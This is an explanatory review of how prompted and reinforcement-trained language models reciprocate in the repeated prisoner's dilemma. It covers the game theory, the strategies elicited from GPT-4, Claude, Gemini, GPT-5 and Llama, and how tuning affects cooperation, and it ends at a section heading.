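# Reciprocity in language-model agents: prompted behaviour compared with reinforcement-trained behaviour

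## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the two sources of reciprocity

Reciprocity, or conditional cooperation, means cooperating with a partner who cooperates and withholding cooperation from one who defects. Economists and biologists have long studied it through a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and computer scientists now have large language models (the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) play the same game. They do this partly because companies deploy these models as agents that act for a user or a firm, and Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, expect agents with conflicting goals to meet more and more often. When they meet, others can easily exploit an agent that never retaliates, but one that never forgives can turn a single misunderstanding into permanent hostility.

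Reciprocity in language models can come from prompting or from further training. Prompted reciprocity is any reciprocity that appears when a researcher describes the game to a general-purpose model, shows it what has happened so far and asks for a move. Trained reciprocity comes from training the model further, with rewards based on a game or on a rule about how to play it. Comparing the two requires some game theory and some knowledge of how the model was trained before it played.

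### The game

In each round two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. The row player's points come first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in the computer tournaments that made the game famous. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in its main tests of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

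In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3; if the partner defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. But two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Over repeated rounds, players who take turns exploiting each other average only 2.5 points each per round, so steady mutual cooperation is the best the two can do together.

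Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can answer today's defection tomorrow. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, so that it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Experimenters commonly use this kind of random stopping to stand in for a game without end; *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), a study of AI agents in repeated games, is one example. Now let the partner play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. A player who always cooperates with this partner expects

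3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once, and goes on defecting, collects 5 and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the general condition. If payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0, defecting alone is worth 1 and mutual cooperation is worth *r*, grim trigger sustains cooperation when *r* + δ ≥ 1. The payoffs above give *r* = (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so the condition is again δ ≥ 1/2.

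When the punishment for defecting is milder, the game must last longer on average to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a player facing it can defect, cooperate through the one round of punishment, and defect again, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation scores at least as well only if δ is 2/3 or higher, which means an average game length of at least three rounds.

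The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in the round before it therefore cannot secure later cooperation, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. An experimenter who wants to see reciprocity without endgame effects still has good reason to leave the length vague or random.

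Repetition makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, but always defecting is still an equilibrium, and so are many mixtures of the two. Game theorists call these results folk theorems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, any fraction of mutual cooperation between none and all is the outcome of some equilibrium, so we cannot predict from theory alone what a language model will do.

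Theory and simulation established early that reciprocity is viable. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, argued that it can get started in an asocial world, thrive among many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, and he attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it. Its reputation has since slipped, and in the closest replication of his tournaments, some twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty. A strategy's score depends heavily on which other strategies are entered.

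### Strategies as five probabilities

A complete strategy prescribes a move after every possible history, and a long game has too many histories to list. Most theoretical work on reciprocity therefore concentrates on memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Five probabilities define such a strategy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, *p*₀, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With the player's own move written first, these outcomes are CC (both cooperated), CD (only the player cooperated), DC (only the partner cooperated) and DD (both defected). Pal and colleagues use this notation for the following seven strategies.

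| Strategy | *p*₀ | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ignores the partner |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the partner |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copies the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | *q* | 1 | *q* | Tit-for-tat, but excuses a defection with small probability *q* |
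| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never cooperates again after a defection |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeats a move that earned 5 or 3, changes one that earned 1 or 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Defects only after being exploited |

All the strategies except always defect open with cooperation and keep cooperating as long as the partner does. They differ in how they respond to defection. The CD column shows whether the strategy retaliates. The DC column shows whether a player who has just exploited the partner stops or continues. Win-stay, lose-shift differs from tit-for-tat here because it keeps exploiting a partner who does not react. A 1 in the DD column gives two players a way out of mutual defection. Grim trigger fits into a one-round memory only because the player's own last move shows whether the trigger has occurred. Once the player has defected, every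 later outcome begins with D, and the strategy defects after any outcome that begins with D.

Generous tit-for-tat deters defection in a long game only if *q* is at most one third. Suppose a player defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the defector loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). Defecting therefore brings no expected gain when 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, which gives the limit of one third. A player who defects in every round averages 1 + 4*q*, which is no more than 3 when *q* is at most one half, so one third is the stricter limit. The general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, taken from a 1985 paper by Molander, also gives one third, although the entry prints 25 per cent for these payoffs.

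Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) named Forgiver in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies a version of the game where players take turns to move. In that version, Forgiver defects once when its partner defects, then returns to cooperation whatever the partner does, and two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection within three rounds. They do not recover this way when both players move at once. Under the probabilities in the table, the victim of the accident retaliates while the other player cooperates. The other player has then been exploited and retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating until another mistake breaks the cycle. Most language-model experiments use this simultaneous game, in which Forgiver is less forgiving than its name suggests.

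Some sensible behaviour requires remembering more than one round. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, give the example of tit-for-two-tats, a simple rule that defects only after two defections in a row. One-round memory cannot express this rule, a limitation they consider particularly important when players make errors. A language model that sees the whole history of a game can use such rules, so its five probabilities only summarise its play and may leave something out.

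### What a model has learned before it plays

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering questions. In instruction tuning, the developers then train the network on example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Some methods fit the preferences directly, but developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on mathematics or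 programming problems whose answers a program can check. This trains the model to work at length before giving an answer.

A prompted chat model has usually had plenty of reinforcement learning, with rewards for general conduct such as being helpful, avoiding harm or getting a proof right. Piche and colleagues observe that present-day training treats other agents as part of a fixed environment. Game-specific training rewards the model for how it plays, judged by its own points, a moral rule or an objective that allows for the partner's reaction. This training usually starts from a model that has already been trained. Piche and colleagues, for example, train a modest set of added weights on top of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model that its developers had tuned to follow instructions. The comparison is thus between general training alone and general training followed by training on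 a game.

If a large commercial model plays generously and a small fine-tuned one plays tit-for-tat, the difference could come from model size, the developers' general training or the game rewards. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after it is trained on the game.

Prompted reciprocity may also come from training text about the prisoner's dilemma. The literature on the game is enormous, and a model that has learned to predict it may recognise the game and reproduce a famous strategy. Researchers try to limit this by disguising the task. Pal and colleagues call the two moves L and R and avoid the game's usual vocabulary; Piche and colleagues use A and B and leave out the game's name. The disguise is probably only partial, however, because the payoffs are still visible and the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are recognisable on their own.

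In older work, small neural networks that learned from scratch, each from its own payoffs, tended to end in mutual defection. Piche and colleagues trace this result to Sandholm and Crites (1996) and Foerster and colleagues (2018). Each network treated its partner as a fixed part of the environment and did not account for how its own moves affected what the partner would learn, so researchers had to build reciprocity into the training method.

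### Stability, tolerance of noise and exploitability

Three tests compare prompted with trained reciprocity. The first is stability. A stable model plays the same strategy when only the surface of the task changes (the names of the moves, the cover story, the order of the options). Its successor should play the same way, and for a trained model, so should a second training run with a different random seed. The test also requires the model to respond when the game itself changes. Pal and colleagues raise the probability that the game ends after each round and the cost of cooperating, and expect a sensible player to become less cooperative in both cases, without reversals. A model that plays Forgiver under every condition is consistent but does not respond to the incentives.

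Added instructions are harder to judge. When Pal and colleagues insert a sentence such as “Think about winning” or “Be a saint”, a model that changes its play is arguably following instructions, which is not a defect in an assistant. This sensitivity becomes a weakness if a phrase that nobody meant as an instruction has the same effect, or if a partner can add the phrase.

A strategy tolerates noise well if it returns to mutual cooperation within a few rounds of a mistake and, when errors are rare, earns close to 3 points a round on average. A player may carry out the wrong move, which game theorists call a tremble, or misread the partner's move, which is a misperception. Either can start retaliation that neither player intended. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting against each other, and over a long game with occasional random errors their average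 falls to (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 2.25 points, the same as two players choosing at random. This holds even if errors are rare, because only another error can end the retaliation. Two grim-trigger players do worse, falling to about 1 point each. A strategy of always cooperating tolerates noise well, so a good score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the strategy concedes to a partner who defects on purpose.

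The third test measures exploitability, which covers both what an opponent can gain by departing from mutual cooperation and what the player can lose. A player can lose even when the opponent gains nothing. Against an opponent who always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating, which gets it 0, and defecting, which gets it 1. The opponent gets 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is no more than it would get from mutual cooperation in an endless game. Forgiver averages 0.5, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. Because the opponent's 5 comes first, any chance that the game will stop makes defecting strictly better for the opponent than cooperating. This explains why Pal and colleagues find that Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium once the game has a positive stopping probability.

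A reasonable standard comes from the theory of partner strategies, which Glynatsi and colleagues define as strategies that never defect first and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. An opponent maximises its own payoff against a partner strategy by cooperating fully. By this standard, a model does well if no opponent can average more than 3 against it and its own average against a persistent defector ends up near 1. Researchers can calculate both figures for a strategy with five known probabilities, but they have no such formula for a model that reads a long history or exchanges messages. Piche and colleagues instead train a new opponent against the fixed model and see how much it learns to extract. Messages matter because an opponent may use them to persuade a model to make a bad move that it would never have made in response to moves alone.

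A stricter standard is the rival strategy, which never earns less than its opponent. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for deterministic strategies that meet this standard and also restore mutual cooperation after rare errors. The two requirements are hard to meet together because a player has to forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which it has just seen. They found no such strategy with a memory of one round, and only eight among the 65,536 with a memory of two. A model that reacts only to the last round therefore cannot meet both requirements, and it would be unfair to mark it down for that.

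## How a prompted model chooses its moves, and the strategies that result

### One round of play

A prompted model plays a repeated game as a series of separate requests and keeps nothing between them, so the experimenter's program has to describe the whole situation again in every round. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-part prompt to do this. The first part states that the model will play ten rounds with the same partner, that it can choose Option J or Option F, and how many points each pair of choices earns. The second part lists both players' choices and points from each earlier round. The third part contains the current round number and a request for the model's choice. One letter stands for cooperating and the other for defecting, but the prompt uses neither word. If the partner is also a model, the program sends it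 the same description from its own point of view, waits for both answers, adds the result to both histories and starts the next round.

The model answers as it produces any other text, by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, but here only the probabilities of the two letters matter. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the program takes the more likely letter, and at temperature 1 it draws a letter at random according to the probabilities. Akata and colleagues used temperature 0 and allowed only one piece of text as an answer, so GPT-4, then OpenAI's largest model, had to move without writing out any reasoning. A strategy in this setting is the way the text of the history affects the probabilities of the two letters.

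Other experimenters have made different choices. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models only that the interaction would last “several rounds”, described only the previous round, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They set the temperature to 0 for four of their five models and ran the fifth, GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, so it could work through the problem before giving its letter. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used temperature 1, showed the models the full history, told them how many rounds they would play, and kept whatever they wrote alongside their moves.

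These written explanations differ considerably between models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word “fairness” 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano, which used “optimal” and “equilibrium” two to three times as often as Claude did. Claude also cooperated far more, which fits its vocabulary. But a model can give a reason that played no part in its choice, so its moves are better evidence of its strategy than its explanations.

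### Watching play and asking directly

Experimenters can find a model's strategy by letting it play and counting how often it cooperates after each kind of round, but some kinds of round may never occur. Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other and themselves, fifteen games in all, with a prompt stating that the game would last at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, so nobody could tell from those games whether a model was playing grim trigger or cooperating unconditionally. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding simple programs that defect, but the counts then depend on which programs they add.

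The other way is to describe each possible previous outcome to the model and ask for a move. Five questions (one about the first round and one about each of the four outcomes) are enough to define a memory-one strategy, and the researcher can then calculate how it would fare against opponents the model has never played. According to Pal and colleagues, Suzuki and Arita had already done something similar in 2024 with two-round histories, in a simulation of how cooperative and selfish instructions spread through a population. Pal and colleagues also summarise *Will systems of LLM agents cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), in which models wrote out a whole strategy in words and then converted it into a computer program.

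Direct questions also have drawbacks. The situations are hypothetical, so the prompt may tell a model that it exploited its partner in the last round when it would never have done so. The prompt also shows much less history than a player would normally have. Pal and colleagues repeated the exercise with the last two rounds in the prompt, which takes 21 questions instead of five and gives some idea of how much the missing history matters.

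Against a partner that always defects, Claude Sonnet 4 would cooperate in every second round if it followed the answers it gives when shown one round of history. If it followed its answers for two rounds of history, it would cooperate only in every third, because it defects for an extra round after its partner exploits it. Llama 3.3 70B becomes more forgiving with the longer history, and its implied cooperation rate rises from about 43 per cent of rounds to about two thirds. A memory-one strategy elicited this way is therefore a fair description of how the model answers that prompt, but an unreliable guide to how it would play with a longer history in view.

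The longer prompt also reveals behaviour that five probabilities cannot describe. GPT-5 normally defects after its partner exploits it, but it cooperated in 46 of 50 answers when it had exploited the partner in the round before that. This is consistent with a strategy that accepts retaliation as deserved.

### GPT-4 as an unforgiving player

Akata and colleagues were the first to report that GPT-4 does not forgive. In their version of the game, players earned 8 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection, while a player who defected alone got 10 and the partner got 0. When GPT-4 played against a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the remaining nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others.

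The journal version of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) added Claude 2 and Llama 2 and reported the results of every pairing. GPT-4's moves matched grim trigger. It cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a program that always cooperates, but against a program that always defects, it cooperated once and never again.

GPT-4 earned 90 points from the program that had defected once, but only 80 from the program that always cooperated, where steady defection would have earned it 100. It exploited the first program but not the second, though both were equally exploitable. This suggests that GPT-4 was responding to the initial defection rather than simply collecting as many points as it could from a harmless partner.

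It is harder to say whether this was a mistake. The prompt announced ten rounds, and always defecting is an equilibrium in a game of known length. Against the one-time defector, tit-for-tat would have earned 74 points, 16 fewer than GPT-4 did. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can maximise payoff here. GPT-4's strategy would be a real drawback with a partner that slips once and then answers defection with defection, because the two would never get back to cooperating.

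GPT-4's reluctance to forgive did not depend much on wording. Akata and colleagues reordered the options, renamed them and replaced points with dollars or coins, and the rate of joint cooperation with the one-time defector stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two versions, both of which used coins. They also tried cover stories, explicit goals and longer games, but the reluctance remained. GPT-4 did return to cooperation in round 3 when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

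### Five models and five strategies

Pal and colleagues asked five models each of the five questions 50 times, in January 2026 or shortly before. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative. As before, the model's own move comes first.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
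| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift, loosely |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat, loosely |

All five models always continue mutual cooperation, and only Gemini ever opens with a defection. When a partner has just exploited them, four always retaliate, while Llama still cooperates about a quarter of the time. That is within the one-third limit that keeps generous tit-for-tat safe in a long game.

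The models differ mostly in what they do after they have defected themselves. After exploiting a cooperating partner, Claude goes back to cooperating at once, GPT-4o keeps defecting, and GPT-5 does each about half the time. After mutual defection, Claude and GPT-5 always offer cooperation again and GPT-4o never does. Two cooperative players would never reach either situation, so the fifteen games between models looked identical.

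The strategy names fit some rows better than others. Claude's answers match Forgiver exactly, and GPT-4o's match grim trigger exactly. Gemini cooperates 42 per cent of the time after mutual defection, which lies between the 0 per cent of grim trigger and the 100 per cent of win-stay, lose-shift. Pal and colleagues call this profile win-stay, lose-shift here, but they call a nearly identical one grim trigger in another of their experiments. Llama is more willing to cooperate after mutual defection than after being exploited, whereas generous tit-for-tat treats the two cases alike.

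At temperature 0, fifty copies of the same question should produce fifty copies of the same answer. When Llama's answers split 13 to 37, the likely reason is that its two letters were almost equally probable and tiny numerical differences between runs decided the outcome. The split therefore probably doesn't reflect a deliberate policy of forgiving 26 per cent of the time, and it could change considerably at another temperature. Even fifty identical answers show only that the model answers this exact prompt consistently. They are not fifty independent observations of its strategy, although the confidence intervals that Pal and colleagues report treat them that way.

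A control experiment by Pal and colleagues helps to distinguish reciprocity from mere cooperation. It presented the same payoffs as a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials, and Gemini defected in 42. These four models cooperate far more when the partner can respond in later rounds, as reciprocity requires. Llama cooperated in all 50 single-round trials, so at least some of its cooperation does not depend on the prospect of a return.

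In an endless game, all five strategies count as partner strategies. If the game has even a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remain equilibria. Claude's and GPT-5's strategies both cooperate after every mutual defection, and they stop being equilibria for the reason already given for Forgiver.

### How the strategies fare in tournaments

Pal and colleagues also ran round-robin tournaments between the elicited strategies, one for each of fifteen versions of the experiment with no competitive or cooperative instruction. Claude won twelve of the fifteen when strategies also played copies of themselves and eleven when they did not, and it never finished below third. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence for the “robust success” of Forgiver.

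The success is narrower than that phrase suggests. In the tournament based on the answers in the table above, Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama all open with cooperation and never break it, so each scores exactly 3 points a round against the other three. Their scores can differ only in games against Gemini, which sometimes opens with a defection. When it does, Claude retaliates and then offers cooperation again, and about every second round the pair has a 42 per cent chance of returning to mutual cooperation for good. GPT-4o never returns to mutual cooperation after such a start. The tournament therefore tests only how well each strategy recovers from an occasional bad start by one other player. Forgiver recovers well, but none of the strategies it faces here is designed to exploit it.

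Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used a tougher set of opponents in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. As Pal and colleagues describe it, two language-model agents entered each tournament with ten established strategies, among them tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift, a random player and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. After each round-robin, strategies reproduced in proportion to their average score, and their offspring played the next one. A strategy that scored well by exploiting weak opponents would thus lose that advantage as those opponents died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the standard payoffs, varied the chance that a game would end after each round, and showed the models the full history.

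They tested older models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and two generations of Gemini. Claude forgave readily, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, and the OpenAI models were relatively cooperative. Pal and colleagues note that these descriptions summarise behaviour over whole games and are not strategies in the strict sense, since the models were responding to up to 20 rounds of history. Even so, the two studies agree in part, which is encouraging because their methods are quite different. In both, Claude is the forgiving player and Gemini keeps exploiting a cooperative partner, at least after it has started doing so.

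### Reciprocity across 25 models

In Affonso's much broader study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games count as cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial of each.

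For each model, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated after its partner cooperated and how often after its partner defected. The last column of the table is the model's overall cooperation rate.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 56.2% |
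| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 53.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Most of these models reciprocate in the basic sense that they cooperate much more often with a partner who has just cooperated. GPT-5 Nano does not, because it hardly ever cooperates with anyone. This is not true of GPT-5 models in general. GPT-5 Mini behaved much like Nano, but the full GPT-5 cooperated readily in Pal and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5.4 reciprocates here.

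Affonso divides the clear reciprocators into strict reciprocators, which the paper compares to tit-for-tat, and grudge-holders, which it compares to grim trigger. A model counts as a grudge-holder if it cooperates after fewer than 3 per cent of its partner's defections. This test cannot separate the two strategies, because tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either. They differ once the partner goes back to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates again but grim trigger keeps defecting. Affonso's figures depend only on the partner's last move, so they don't distinguish that situation from ordinary mutual cooperation. A lower rate of cooperation after the partner cooperates might be a sign of grudges, but in the Gemini 3 models it also reflects their tendency to defect in the final round.

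The division between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders also rests on small numbers. Claude Opus 4.6, which Affonso classes as a strict reciprocator, cooperated in about eight of the 179 rounds that followed a partner's defection. Gemini 3 Pro, classed as a grudge-holder, cooperated in about five of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 1.5 per cent of such rounds, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, yet Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The evidence for Gemini 3 Flash is firmer, since it cooperated in only about six of 1,875 such rounds, but this doesn't show whether it would forgive a partner who had returned to cooperation.

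The figures rule out Forgiver for all six of Affonso's Claude models. Against a steady defector, Forgiver would cooperate after half of the partner's defections, and each of these models cooperates after fewer than 10 per cent. They may differ from the Claude Sonnet 4 that Pal and colleagues questioned because they are later versions. They may also differ because they saw the whole history, since Claude Sonnet 4 became less forgiving when the prompt grew from one round to two. The two studies have no Claude model in common, so we cannot separate these explanations.

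Overall cooperation rates are harder to interpret than conditional rates because the larger models met different partners. Affonso notes that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 30 percentage points more than Claude Haiku 4.5 and suggests that Anthropic's more capable models may be more cooperative. But Opus's partner had just cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds counted, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku's. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of partners and responded to each move as it did in the experiment, it would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for Haiku. This adjustment is rough, since partners often cooperate because the model did so first, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the experiment's design.

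The study has other limits. It has one author, and one trial per combination leaves wide margins of error for the larger models, as Affonso acknowledges. The methods section gives 54,560 trials for the sixteen smaller models alone, but the whole dataset contains only 51,906. The newest models in it are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the table describes models from around the start of 2026. These limits don't cast much doubt on the large contrasts, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, but differences of a few points deserve little weight.

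### Why Llama looks generous in one study and perverse in the other

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B but got conflicting results. Pal and colleagues found it the most generous of their five models. Affonso found that it cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, a pattern he calls anti-reciprocal and could not match to any known strategy. If the model really played this way, a partner could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

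In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Llama cooperated in 99 of 100 answers when its partner had just cooperated and in 41 of 100 when its partner had just defected. Affonso's corresponding figures are 14 per cent and 22 per cent. A change of prompt might produce the difference in the rates after defection, so the real conflict is over how Llama treats a partner who cooperates.

Neither the information the models had nor the sampling temperature can explain the gap by itself. Affonso's models knew the length of the game and saw its full history, but so did Llama in one of Pal and colleagues' experiments, where it cooperated in every round. If Llama picks the cooperative letter at temperature 0, that letter is the more likely of the two, so Llama should still pick it at least half the time at temperature 1 when given the same prompt.

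Pooling is a more plausible explanation. Affonso's rates combine ten games and many partners, and a combined rate can reverse the pattern in each of its parts. For example, a model that ignores its partner might cooperate 10 per cent of the time in one game and 30 per cent in another, while its partners cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds in the first game and 20 per cent in the second. With equal numbers of rounds, the model cooperates after 14 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves and 26 per cent of their defections, so it looks anti-reciprocal. These numbers are invented, but the resulting rates are close to Llama's. The cooperation games also include one about whether to go to a crowded bar, where the sensible move is to do the opposite of what others do.

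The format may have contributed too. Affonso drew the two letters at random for each trial and shuffled the order of the options in each round, and the supplementary notes suggest that the letter for cooperation could even change during a game. Most models evidently handled this, since their reciprocity is so clear, but a model that kept track of the letters and lost track of their meaning would produce strange results. The program that recorded the moves searched each response for one of the letters, so it could record the wrong move if a response discussed both options. Affonso reports that fewer than 1 per cent of responses failed this step, but that figure counts only responses with no recognisable letter and excludes any where the program picked the wrong one.

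Further evidence makes it doubtful that Llama is perverse by disposition. In Affonso's trust games, where a player decides how much money to hand to a partner who may return some of it, Llama scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the average for every other developer's models. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence about the chance that the game would end, Llama changed from a generous player to a grim-trigger player, but it still rewarded mutual cooperation every time. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, *Nicer than humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) likewise found that an earlier Llama 3 model resembled grim trigger, which never defects against a partner that has always cooperated.

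The anti-reciprocal result is therefore more likely to come from the pooling or the format than from a real tendency to punish cooperation, though nobody has shown this. Affonso has published the round-by-round data, so a researcher could check this by recalculating Llama's two rates for the standard prisoner's dilemma alone, separately for each opponent.

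## What each stage of training does to reciprocity

Ideally, researchers would measure how a stage of training affects reciprocity by having versions of the same model from just before and just after that stage play the same repeated game. Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from open models, models whose reasoning users can switch on and off, and comparisons between models that differ in several ways at once.

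### From base model to chat model

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with versions that the same developers had tuned, usually with both instruction and preference training. The models predicted people's choices in games instead of playing the games themselves. Each model received the rules and history of a game from the position of a person who had played it, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next choice. A model scored well if these probabilities correlated with people's actual choices.

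Some of the data came from an experiment by Akata and colleagues, in which 195 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten rounds of a coordination game against GPT-4. On these two games, the base model predicted people better in 81 pairs and the tuned model in 13. With bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games included, base models did better in 213 comparisons and tuned models in 22. The prompt format doesn't explain the difference, because base models still did better about five times as often when both models in a pair received plain text, and also when both received the conversational format that only the tuned model had seen in training.

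The result reversed in single-round games, where tuned models won about four to one, and in the opening round of longer games, before there was any history to react to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model towards the way people ought to play. That is a reasonable guide to simple decisions, but a poor one to how people reciprocate and retaliate over many rounds.

This is good evidence that tuning changes how a model responds to history, which reciprocity depends on, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. A tuned model might predict people badly because it forgives more than people do, or because it punishes every defection when people punish only some. The tally of 81 to 13 also combines the prisoner's dilemma with a game that doesn't involve defection, and the pairs don't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

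The same probabilities could show the direction, because a model playing from that position would choose its move from them. This would require averaging them separately after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects, for both the base and tuned model in each pair.

There seems to be little direct evidence comparing base and tuned models. Shapira and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic comparison of the two as predictors of strategic behaviour. Base models are also hard to test. When the researchers replaced their structured prompt with natural language, base models put so little probability on any of the permitted choices that the results were unusable.

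### Differences between companies

There are few matched pairs, and comparing companies instead cannot isolate the effect of a tuning method, because companies also differ in the text they collect, the size of their models, the examples they use for instruction tuning and the amount of reasoning training they do. Affonso reports that the provider predicts a model's cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. He suggests that Anthropic's models cooperate more because of constitutional AI, a method in which a written set of principles guides the feedback that a model learns from, but he accepts that he cannot identify the cause from his data.

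The ranking of predictors is doubtful. Affonso supports it with an average and a range for each provider and reports no formal test, since most providers have only a few models in the study. Grouping his 25 cooperation rates by provider accounts for about 40 per cent of their variance, but seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Separating the nine larger models from the sixteen mostly smaller ones accounts for 36 per cent, while two random groups would account for about 4. This split also reflects the different opponents that the larger models met, but the data still don't show that provider matters more than size.

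They also don't show that it matters more than reasoning. Affonso counts only three of the 25 models as thinking models, leaving out GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro, which OpenAI and Google trained to reason.

Among the larger models, the four from Anthropic cooperated in 69 to 72 per cent of rounds, and the five from OpenAI and Google in 23 to 56 per cent. This difference between companies disappears among the smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, less than the most cooperative small models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, so whatever Anthropic does differently doesn't make all of its models unusually cooperative.

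### Reasoning in a single round

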